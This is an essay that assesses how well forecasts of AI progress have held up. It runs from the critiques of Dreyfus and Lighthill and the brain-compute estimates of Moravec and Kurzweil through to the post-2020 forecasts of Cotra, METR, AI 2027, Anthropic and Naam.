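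According to The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, complained in 1968 that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as evidence that none existed. Papert was right about chess, because Deep Blue later became the best player in the world mostly by searching through possible moves, at about 200 million positions a second.

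Dreyfus's argument about language had a similar flaw. He pointed out that a word's meaning depends on its context, which is made of other words whose meanings also depend on context. He argued that a computer would therefore have to settle every word before it could settle any word. But a computer can often handle this kind of circular dependence by making a guess and improving it. Suppose x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2. Each number depends on the other, but if we start with both at zero and keep recalculating, they approach 2. A transformer does something loosely similar when it uses the other words to adjust its representation of each word, layer after layer.

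Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by reading "digital computer" in the report as a digital computer running the programs of the day, which seems too generous. Dreyfus wrote that further progress on the hard tasks would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and that the only existing prototype was the brain. He cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested in 1961 that such tasks might need a machine in which no single component has a simple, describable function. This fairly describes a neural network. But Shannon had also said in the same discussion that a digital computer could in principle imitate any machine that someone could describe exactly. Today's neural networks run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about the hardware, though roughly right about the programs.

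In 1972 Hubert Dreyfus expanded his earlier report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, which argued that human skill depends on unconscious processes that formal rules can never fully capture. Networks that learn from examples avoided this problem, since nobody has to write the rules down.

### Lighthill's report

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's research council in 1973. He approved of research on automation and on computer models of the brain, but thought little of the work meant to connect them, especially on general-purpose robots. He found that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised.

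Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a problem has ten options at each step, six steps give a million combinations and twelve give a trillion, so a program that works on a toy problem may be useless on a real one. He thought programs did well only where people had built in a lot of knowledge about the subject.

This was a good guide to the next 15 years but a bad one after that. The commercial successes of the 1980s were expert systems, programs built from the rules that specialists follow in one narrow job. One that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. General methods that learned from data later overtook these hand-built systems, as Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*.

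The report also made its forecast of disappointing AI research in Britain more likely to come true. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook's account that the report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

### Counting the brain's calculations

Muehlhauser mentions only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. In each, the forecaster estimated the brain's computing power and worked out when computers would match it.

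Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought engineers understood best. His 1998 version has three steps:

1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with about a million points. Doing the same work on a computer takes about 100 instructions per point, or 10⁹ a second.
2. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
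3. At the rate computers were improving, cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain's computing speed at 10¹³ operations a second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it by 2030. Graphics cards reached that speed in about 2017, about 13 years early. In 2022 a $1,599 graphics card for video games could do about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second.

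In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing speed from the connections between its neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2020. The fastest hardware $1,000 could buy at that time was about 500 times slower, though counting less precise arithmetic would narrow the gap.

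Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 200 times Moravec's, but the difference has surprisingly little effect on the predicted date. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of g each year, getting the target wrong by a factor of r moves the date by ln r / ln g years. With the 1.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 200-fold error moves it by 13 years. The method can therefore give a reasonable date even if nobody knows much about brains, so a good date is weak evidence that the estimate of the brain was right.

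The comparison also left out the compute needed for training. A brain doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would do about 6 × 10²² in its first 20 years, but training the largest AI models has taken more than a thousand times as many. Later forecasters addressed this with "biological anchors", which also estimate training compute.

A bigger problem with forecasting AI from hardware is that a fast computer still needs the right software. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish progress that takes hard work and money, which they call "grind", from progress that takes insight. People predict the first kind quite well. Hardware forecasts assume that AI needs only grind, but Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't explain why it would need no new insights.

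AI did need new ideas, including the transformer, but they came at about the same time as the hardware, probably not just by luck. Moravec had observed that AI tends to improve when researchers get faster computers, and cheap computing lets them test ideas that were once impractical. For example, AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, was trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

The same forecasters did much worse on how AI would work. Moravec expected robots to reach roughly the level of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020 and a monkey by 2030, with human reasoning last. Instead, computers were proving new theorems while robots still struggled with housework. Kurzweil thought that detailed brain scans would show engineers how to program a mind, but language models learned mainly from text. He also wrongly expected people to dictate most of their writing by 2009.

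Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on his forecast that requires much longer conversations, but he looks likely to be right or nearly so. In 1950 Turing predicted that by 2000 machines would fool 30 per cent of judges after five minutes, which was too early by a decade or two.

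In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He based this largely on the growth of computing power and data. The forecast looked eccentric to many people at the time and looks sensible now, but nobody can score it properly yet, because Legg gave a 40 per cent chance to human-level AI arriving between 2028 and 2050.

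### Is AI always twenty years away?

From a collection of 257 predictions about AI, Armstrong and Sotala took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. People writing at about the same time often gave dates 50 years apart.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a joke that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of it. They found more support for another joke, that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the predictions they attributed to experts, 21 of 62 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others. One explanation they discuss is that a forecast this far ahead makes the forecaster's work seem important, but its failure can't embarrass them during their career.

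"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) concluded that experts' forecasts of when AI would arrive were indistinguishable from non-experts' forecasts, and also from 15 earlier forecasts that had already failed. The comparison with failed forecasts was weak, because only forecasts with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake because, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out, the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, and the *Life* journalist Darrach counted as an expert while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Sotala's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*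 (2016) accepts the correction and notes that the error was found because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. "AGI researchers" are those who were working specifically on general AI:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
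| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ in their forecasts, though some contain very few people. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead remains, but mainly among AGI researchers and futurists.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a further clean-up, which removed duplicates, survey results and predictions about other things, and added some missing predictions. This cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. The median date stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046 because of a few extreme values. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts did not repeat the 2012 analysis on the cleaned data.

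The cleaned-up data also only partly support the joke about 20 years. All six predictions from before 1980 expected AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6 per cent of the time, so the early forecasters seem to have been unusually hopeful. A forecast of 20 years made in 1960 was badly wrong, but one made around 2010, when much of the collection dates from, may well turn out to be right.

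### How much this record can support

These cases cannot give a reliable success rate because there are few of them and the forecasters influenced one another. Legg has credited Kurzweil's book with shaping his views, so their two successes are not fully independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the cleaned collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

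Many forecasts are also too vague to score. Critics will never agree on when a computer first wrote music of considerable aesthetic value. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" was uninformative because the range was so wide that it was almost certain to be right. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that vagueness is a problem in long-range forecasting generally.

People mostly remember the bold forecasts, such as Simon's and Minsky's, which make the field's record look worse than it was. The great majority of early AI papers gave no date. Shannon wrote in 1963 that neural network research had a long-range future but that he expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two, and he was right. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. They were also right, but they are rarely quoted in articles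 about the history of AI hype.

Chess allows a fairer comparison than most of these cases because two forecasts were about the same event. Simon and Newell's 1957 forecast was 30 years too early. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs' performance and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. Deep Blue did so in 1997. One success doesn't prove much, but by 1990 forecasters could measure how fast the programs were improving, which wasn't possible in 1957.

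Single discoveries remain much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They thought its age suggested that a proof probably wasn't close. By the rule Alexander used for new paradigms, the hypothesis, which had been open for 153 years in 2012, had about a 6 per cent chance of being proved by 2022. That figure is based only on the problem's age, not on how much mathematicians' tools might improve. Armstrong and Sotala thought that any insights needed for AI would be even harder to predict, because nobody could say what they were, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was clearly stated.

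## How have forecasts made since 2020 turned out?

Most people who have forecast AI progress since 2020 underestimated it. The main exceptions are some leaders of AI companies and *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that overestimated progress on most measures for over a year. Forecasters who extended a measured trend usually did better than those who relied on judgement, though they often underestimated progress too. Several of the best-known forecasts are for dates still to come, so only their intermediate predictions can be checked so far.

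### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. Like Moravec, she started from the brain, but she estimated the compute for training a human-level system as well as for running one. Her method had three steps:

1. Guess how much compute the training would take. Cotra made several guesses, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. One came from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the brains in the history of evolution.
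2. Project how fast effective compute would grow as companies spent more, chips got cheaper and algorithms improved.
3. Find the year in which effective compute would reach the requirement.

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her assumptions held up well, but the date now looks about 20 years too late. The article draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's data. She was fairly close on spending and chip prices. Her big mistake was to expect algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, when they improved by about 200 per cent. As a result, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

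A simplified calculation shows how much this one number mattered. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute, which is roughly the distance Astral Codex Ten describes:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's figures with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

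Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the same study of image recognition that Lu used. In that study, efficiency doubled every 16 months, or improved by 68 per cent a year. She lowered that rate because she thought progress would be slower on a harder goal than on a narrow test that researchers could aim at directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

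Cotra's critics were right about different things. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but he also thought a new paradigm would make the whole calculation irrelevant, and no such paradigm has arrived so far. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers. Cotra had put the chance of a date as early as today's typical forecast at less than 10 per cent.

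When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 version of researcher Tom Davidson's model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030. This is encouraging for the method, but it isn't a successful forecast, because Crox knew in 2025 which number to change and nobody has built the system whose arrival the model predicts. The corrected figure could also be wrong, since estimates of algorithmic progress still range from about twofold to 60-fold a year.

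### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has asked thousands of AI researchers when they expect various milestones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues. The forecast for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

A shift of 13 years between surveys taken one year apart suggests that the earlier answers had little basis. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so it was reasonable for researchers to change their minds, but a careful forecaster in 2022 would already have allowed for the possibility of something like it. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the shift itself.

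As of early 2026, nobody had published a newer survey on that scale. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. Nobody will be able to score those forecasts for a long time, but the revisions were in the same direction as those in the AI Impacts surveys.

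### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores can be checked sooner. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and just over 50 per cent by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress, but a Google model reached about 50 per cent in June 2022, three years early.

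In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated their predictions. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts, who followed AI more closely, gave it about 9 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but their forecast underestimated progress, as did the one on MATH.

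A later contest went much better. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
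| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their worst forecast was on Cybench. Judging by the reasons they gave, some had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might look dangerous.

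Forecasters did worse at predicting what AI would do outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the organisers had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue only to double or triple. Tripling from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

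They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models, giving 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent each time. However, they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2 per cent when the actual figure was about 0.6 per cent.

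Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. Their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. So accuracy over one year is a poor guide to which longer-range forecasts to trust.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record, with 69 predictions for the year ahead made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 (48 per cent) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This success rate is hard to judge because the predictions have no probabilities attached, and anyone could score nearly 100 per cent by predicting only obvious things.

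### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, argued in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that scaling laws were observations that might not last, and that larger models would not gain real understanding. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules.

Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was wrong if read as a forecast that deep learning would soon stop improving much. GPT-4 came out a year later, and progress has since sped up. Marcus could fairly reply that he gave no date and that his main claim was about understanding, but both points make the essay hard to score as a forecast.

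In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credited much of the recent improvement to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check the code a model writes, and called this a vindication of his view. He is partly right, because these tools help a great deal. But the neural network produces the code and the response when that code fails, and the same tools were much less useful to the models of 2022. Marcus also pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is a good argument against panic over one model, but the continuing upward trend also means that progress has not hit a wall.

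His predictions for specific dates have been more accurate. For 2024 he predicted seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, a price war, modest profits, no reliable way to stop models making up facts, and no massive advance. The first four were broadly right, but the prediction of no massive advance is doubtful because OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, that September, and reasoning models turned out to be a large advance.

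At the end of 2024 Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that included turning mathematical proofs into a form computers can check, writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage breaks even on average if AI has about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding. The task on proofs now looks achievable or already achieved. But Marcus wins if AI fails at any three tasks, and in November 2026 Mowshowitz's *AI #196* still described AI as remarkably bad at writing.

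### METR's straight line

METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. METR concluded that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carried over to real work. A working month is about 167 hours, or 200 times 50 minutes, so reaching it would take 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years.

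Lee gives METR's estimates for later models, which we can compare with that line:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon on the seven-month trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.2 hours | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 12 hours |

Progress was faster than the trend each time. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even its low end, five hours, is nearly twice what the trend implied. Going from 50 minutes to five hours in a year means doubling every 4.6 months, and going to 12 hours means doubling every 3.1 months. At these rates, AI would reach month-long tasks between early 2027 and early 2028. METR has revised its set of tasks since 2025, so the older and newer figures aren't perfectly comparable.

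Extrapolation also underestimated progress at the 80% success level. In late 2025, an extrapolation put the 80% horizon at about three hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in spring 2026.

METR predicted progress on its own kind of task fairly well, if too cautiously, but a forecast for ordinary jobs needs more evidence that METR's results apply to real work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, none of the models in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks.

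### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company whose AI takes over its programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Many readers thought the group expected superintelligence by then. The group later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The two differ because the forecast has a long tail of later dates, which put most of the probability after 2027 even though no other year was as likely.

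The scenario contains many specific numbers, which is a great virtue in a forecast. In February 2026 its creators compared them with what had happened in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that reality had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
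| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how they average the predictions. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which mostly grew on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75 per cent instead. They also found an error in their original graph of time horizons. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it. The same forecast therefore looks much too fast when judged by the graph and accurate when judged by the model. The graph is the fairer test because it is what people saw.

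When they regraded the scenario in August 2026, they found that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, after METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. In the scenario, AI did not reach that speed-up until five months later. Less than three months before this calculation, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

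They moved their dates later during 2025 and have now moved them much earlier. All of them expect that in 2027 a company could replace its human AI researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. This seems a large change to base mainly on one report, which covers one company and has much of its evidence removed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 below 50 per cent. He worries that some people are overreacting.

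Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has had a similar record. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to judge. The prediction it rates as wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade away.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, and developers could run millions of copies of it. The company gave no probability, and its leaders sometimes said they expected such AI and sometimes said only that it could arrive.

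Ryan Greenblatt proposed a test of Anthropic's forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The forecast would count as wrong if AI clearly could not automate nearly all AI research, or most remote office work, by the start of July 2027. Writing in late 2025, he gave the forecast about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

Greenblatt also worked out intermediate targets. By September 2026, AI would have to complete 90 per cent of engineering tasks that take a person a few weeks, and most of those that take many months. Nothing published suggests that AI came close to this. At OpenAI and Google, AI could reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of a few minutes. But Anthropic did not set these targets, and it has not published comparable figures.

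Greenblatt may have been too cautious himself. He expected AI to make research engineers perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. METR estimated that by November 2026 Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Doubling overall progress is harder than doubling the engineers' speed. Anthropic's full forecast still looks unlikely to come true on time, but a 6 per cent chance now seems low.

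### Naam's nine minutes

The most serious challenge to the trend forecasts came in November 2026, when the technologist Ramez Naam argued that forecasters had measured the wrong thing. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The tasks were 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the estimates were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

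If the gap stayed constant, the forecasts would only come true later. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is a delay of about three years if horizons double every seven months and 20 months if they double every four. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either forecast implied. If this continues, real work will fall further behind the graphs. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports.

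Forecasters have several possible replies. The first, which Naam himself mentions, is that METR had warned that its times come from generally skilled programmers, and that someone who knows a project well may finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's figures are based on their own experts' speed, the gaps could shrink from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four. *AI 2027* also said in advance that times on benchmarks and in real work might differ a lot.

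Another reply concerns the 80% standard. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task of length t is 1/(1 + t/h), so that h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then h/4. If 15% of tasks fail whatever their length, because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks, the 50% horizon falls only to 0.7h, but the 80% horizon falls to h/16. A small share of such tasks can make a capable model look as if it can only do very short ones. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these tasks, and says his conclusions don't depend much on the size of the correction.

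The longer horizons are also estimates rather than measurements, so some of the gap may come from converting index scores into hours.

These replies could explain much of the gap, but employers have to deal with unclear instructions and broken tools, so a forecast that ignores them will still exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam's figures show that forecasters need to track real tasks directly, but not that AI has stopped improving at them. Naam forecasts that AI's contribution to AI research won't lead to a runaway acceleration soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, however, Naam (2026) noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and wrote that he "could well be next".

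### Which way the errors ran

| Forecast | Made | Method | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: yearly growth of effective compute | 2020 | Trends and judgement | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | Too slow |
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH score in 2022 | 2021 | Professional forecasters | 13% | 50% | Too slow |
| Tournament: olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Debate among forecasters | 2% or 9% chance | Happened | Too slow |
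| Marcus: deep learning hits a wall | 2022 | Argument | No number or date | Rapid progress | Too slow |
| 2025 contest: five benchmarks | 2025 | Survey | See above | Two close, two higher, one lower | Mixed |
| 2025 contest: company revenue | 2025 | Survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| METR's trend: horizon in February 2026 | 2025 | Trend | 2.7 hours | 12 hours | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: events of 2025 | 2025 | Scenario | Pace of 100% | About 65% | Too fast |
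| Anthropic: powerful AI | 2025 | Company's judgement | By early 2027 | Not yet due | Open |

Most of the errors were underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, came to the same conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

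These forecasts are less independent than they look in a table. Many were wrong for the same reasons, such as the rapid growth in spending after ChatGPT and the success of reasoning models. If a single cause, such as a shortage of money, slowed progress, most of today's forecasts could prove too fast at the same time. Simply adding a correction for past underestimates would then make the error worse.

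Whether forecasts were too high or too low also depends on what people were predicting. Forecasts of AI's test scores were mostly too low, while forecasts of its usefulness at work, such as *AI 2027*'s figures for how much AI would help researchers in 2025, were often too high. Revenue is an important exception, because it grew faster than either the contest's forecasters or *AI 2027* predicted.

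Simple trends have a good record compared with judgement, but few people have tested the two on the same question. The Cybench forecasts are a small piece of evidence in favour of trends, since part of the error came from people who ignored the trend. Forecasting itself is another example. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By July 2026, start-ups were reporting large profits from AI forecasts on prediction markets. The start-ups have a commercial interest in these reports, but the trend still gave a much closer prediction than an expert who thought forecasting would need human judgement for decades.

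Forecasts that extrapolated trends failed when the pace of progress changed. In March 2025, Todd extrapolated existing trends to the end of 2026, and his numbers were too low. A METR trend fitted only to recent models would have done better than the one with a seven-month doubling time, but nobody could be sure in early 2025 that the faster pace would last. Forecasters have to judge how many years of data to use, and in this case their choice changed the predicted date for month-long tasks by several years.

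### Did anyone foresee the mathematics?

In autumn 2026 AI systems solved a series of famous open problems. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The first computer-checked version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The series of results astonished even the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had followed AI closely for years and worked at OpenAI.

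The contest forecasters predicted the 2025 score on FrontierMath almost exactly. But FrontierMath's problems already have known answers, so nobody could have inferred from a score of 41 per cent that AI would solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century. The olympiad forecasts were even less helpful, since most participants in the 2022 tournament didn't expect AI to match the best schoolchildren by 2025.

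Anthropic came closest. In an October 2024 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the ability to "prove unsolved mathematical theorems" as a property of powerful AI. The company later predicted that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. The prediction about theorems came true on time, though many people had thought it absurd.

But Amodei expected AI to gain mathematical ability along with other skills. The same sentence in his essay says that powerful AI could write extremely good novels. In November 2026, AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis but still wrote badly, and no well-known forecast had predicted that combination.
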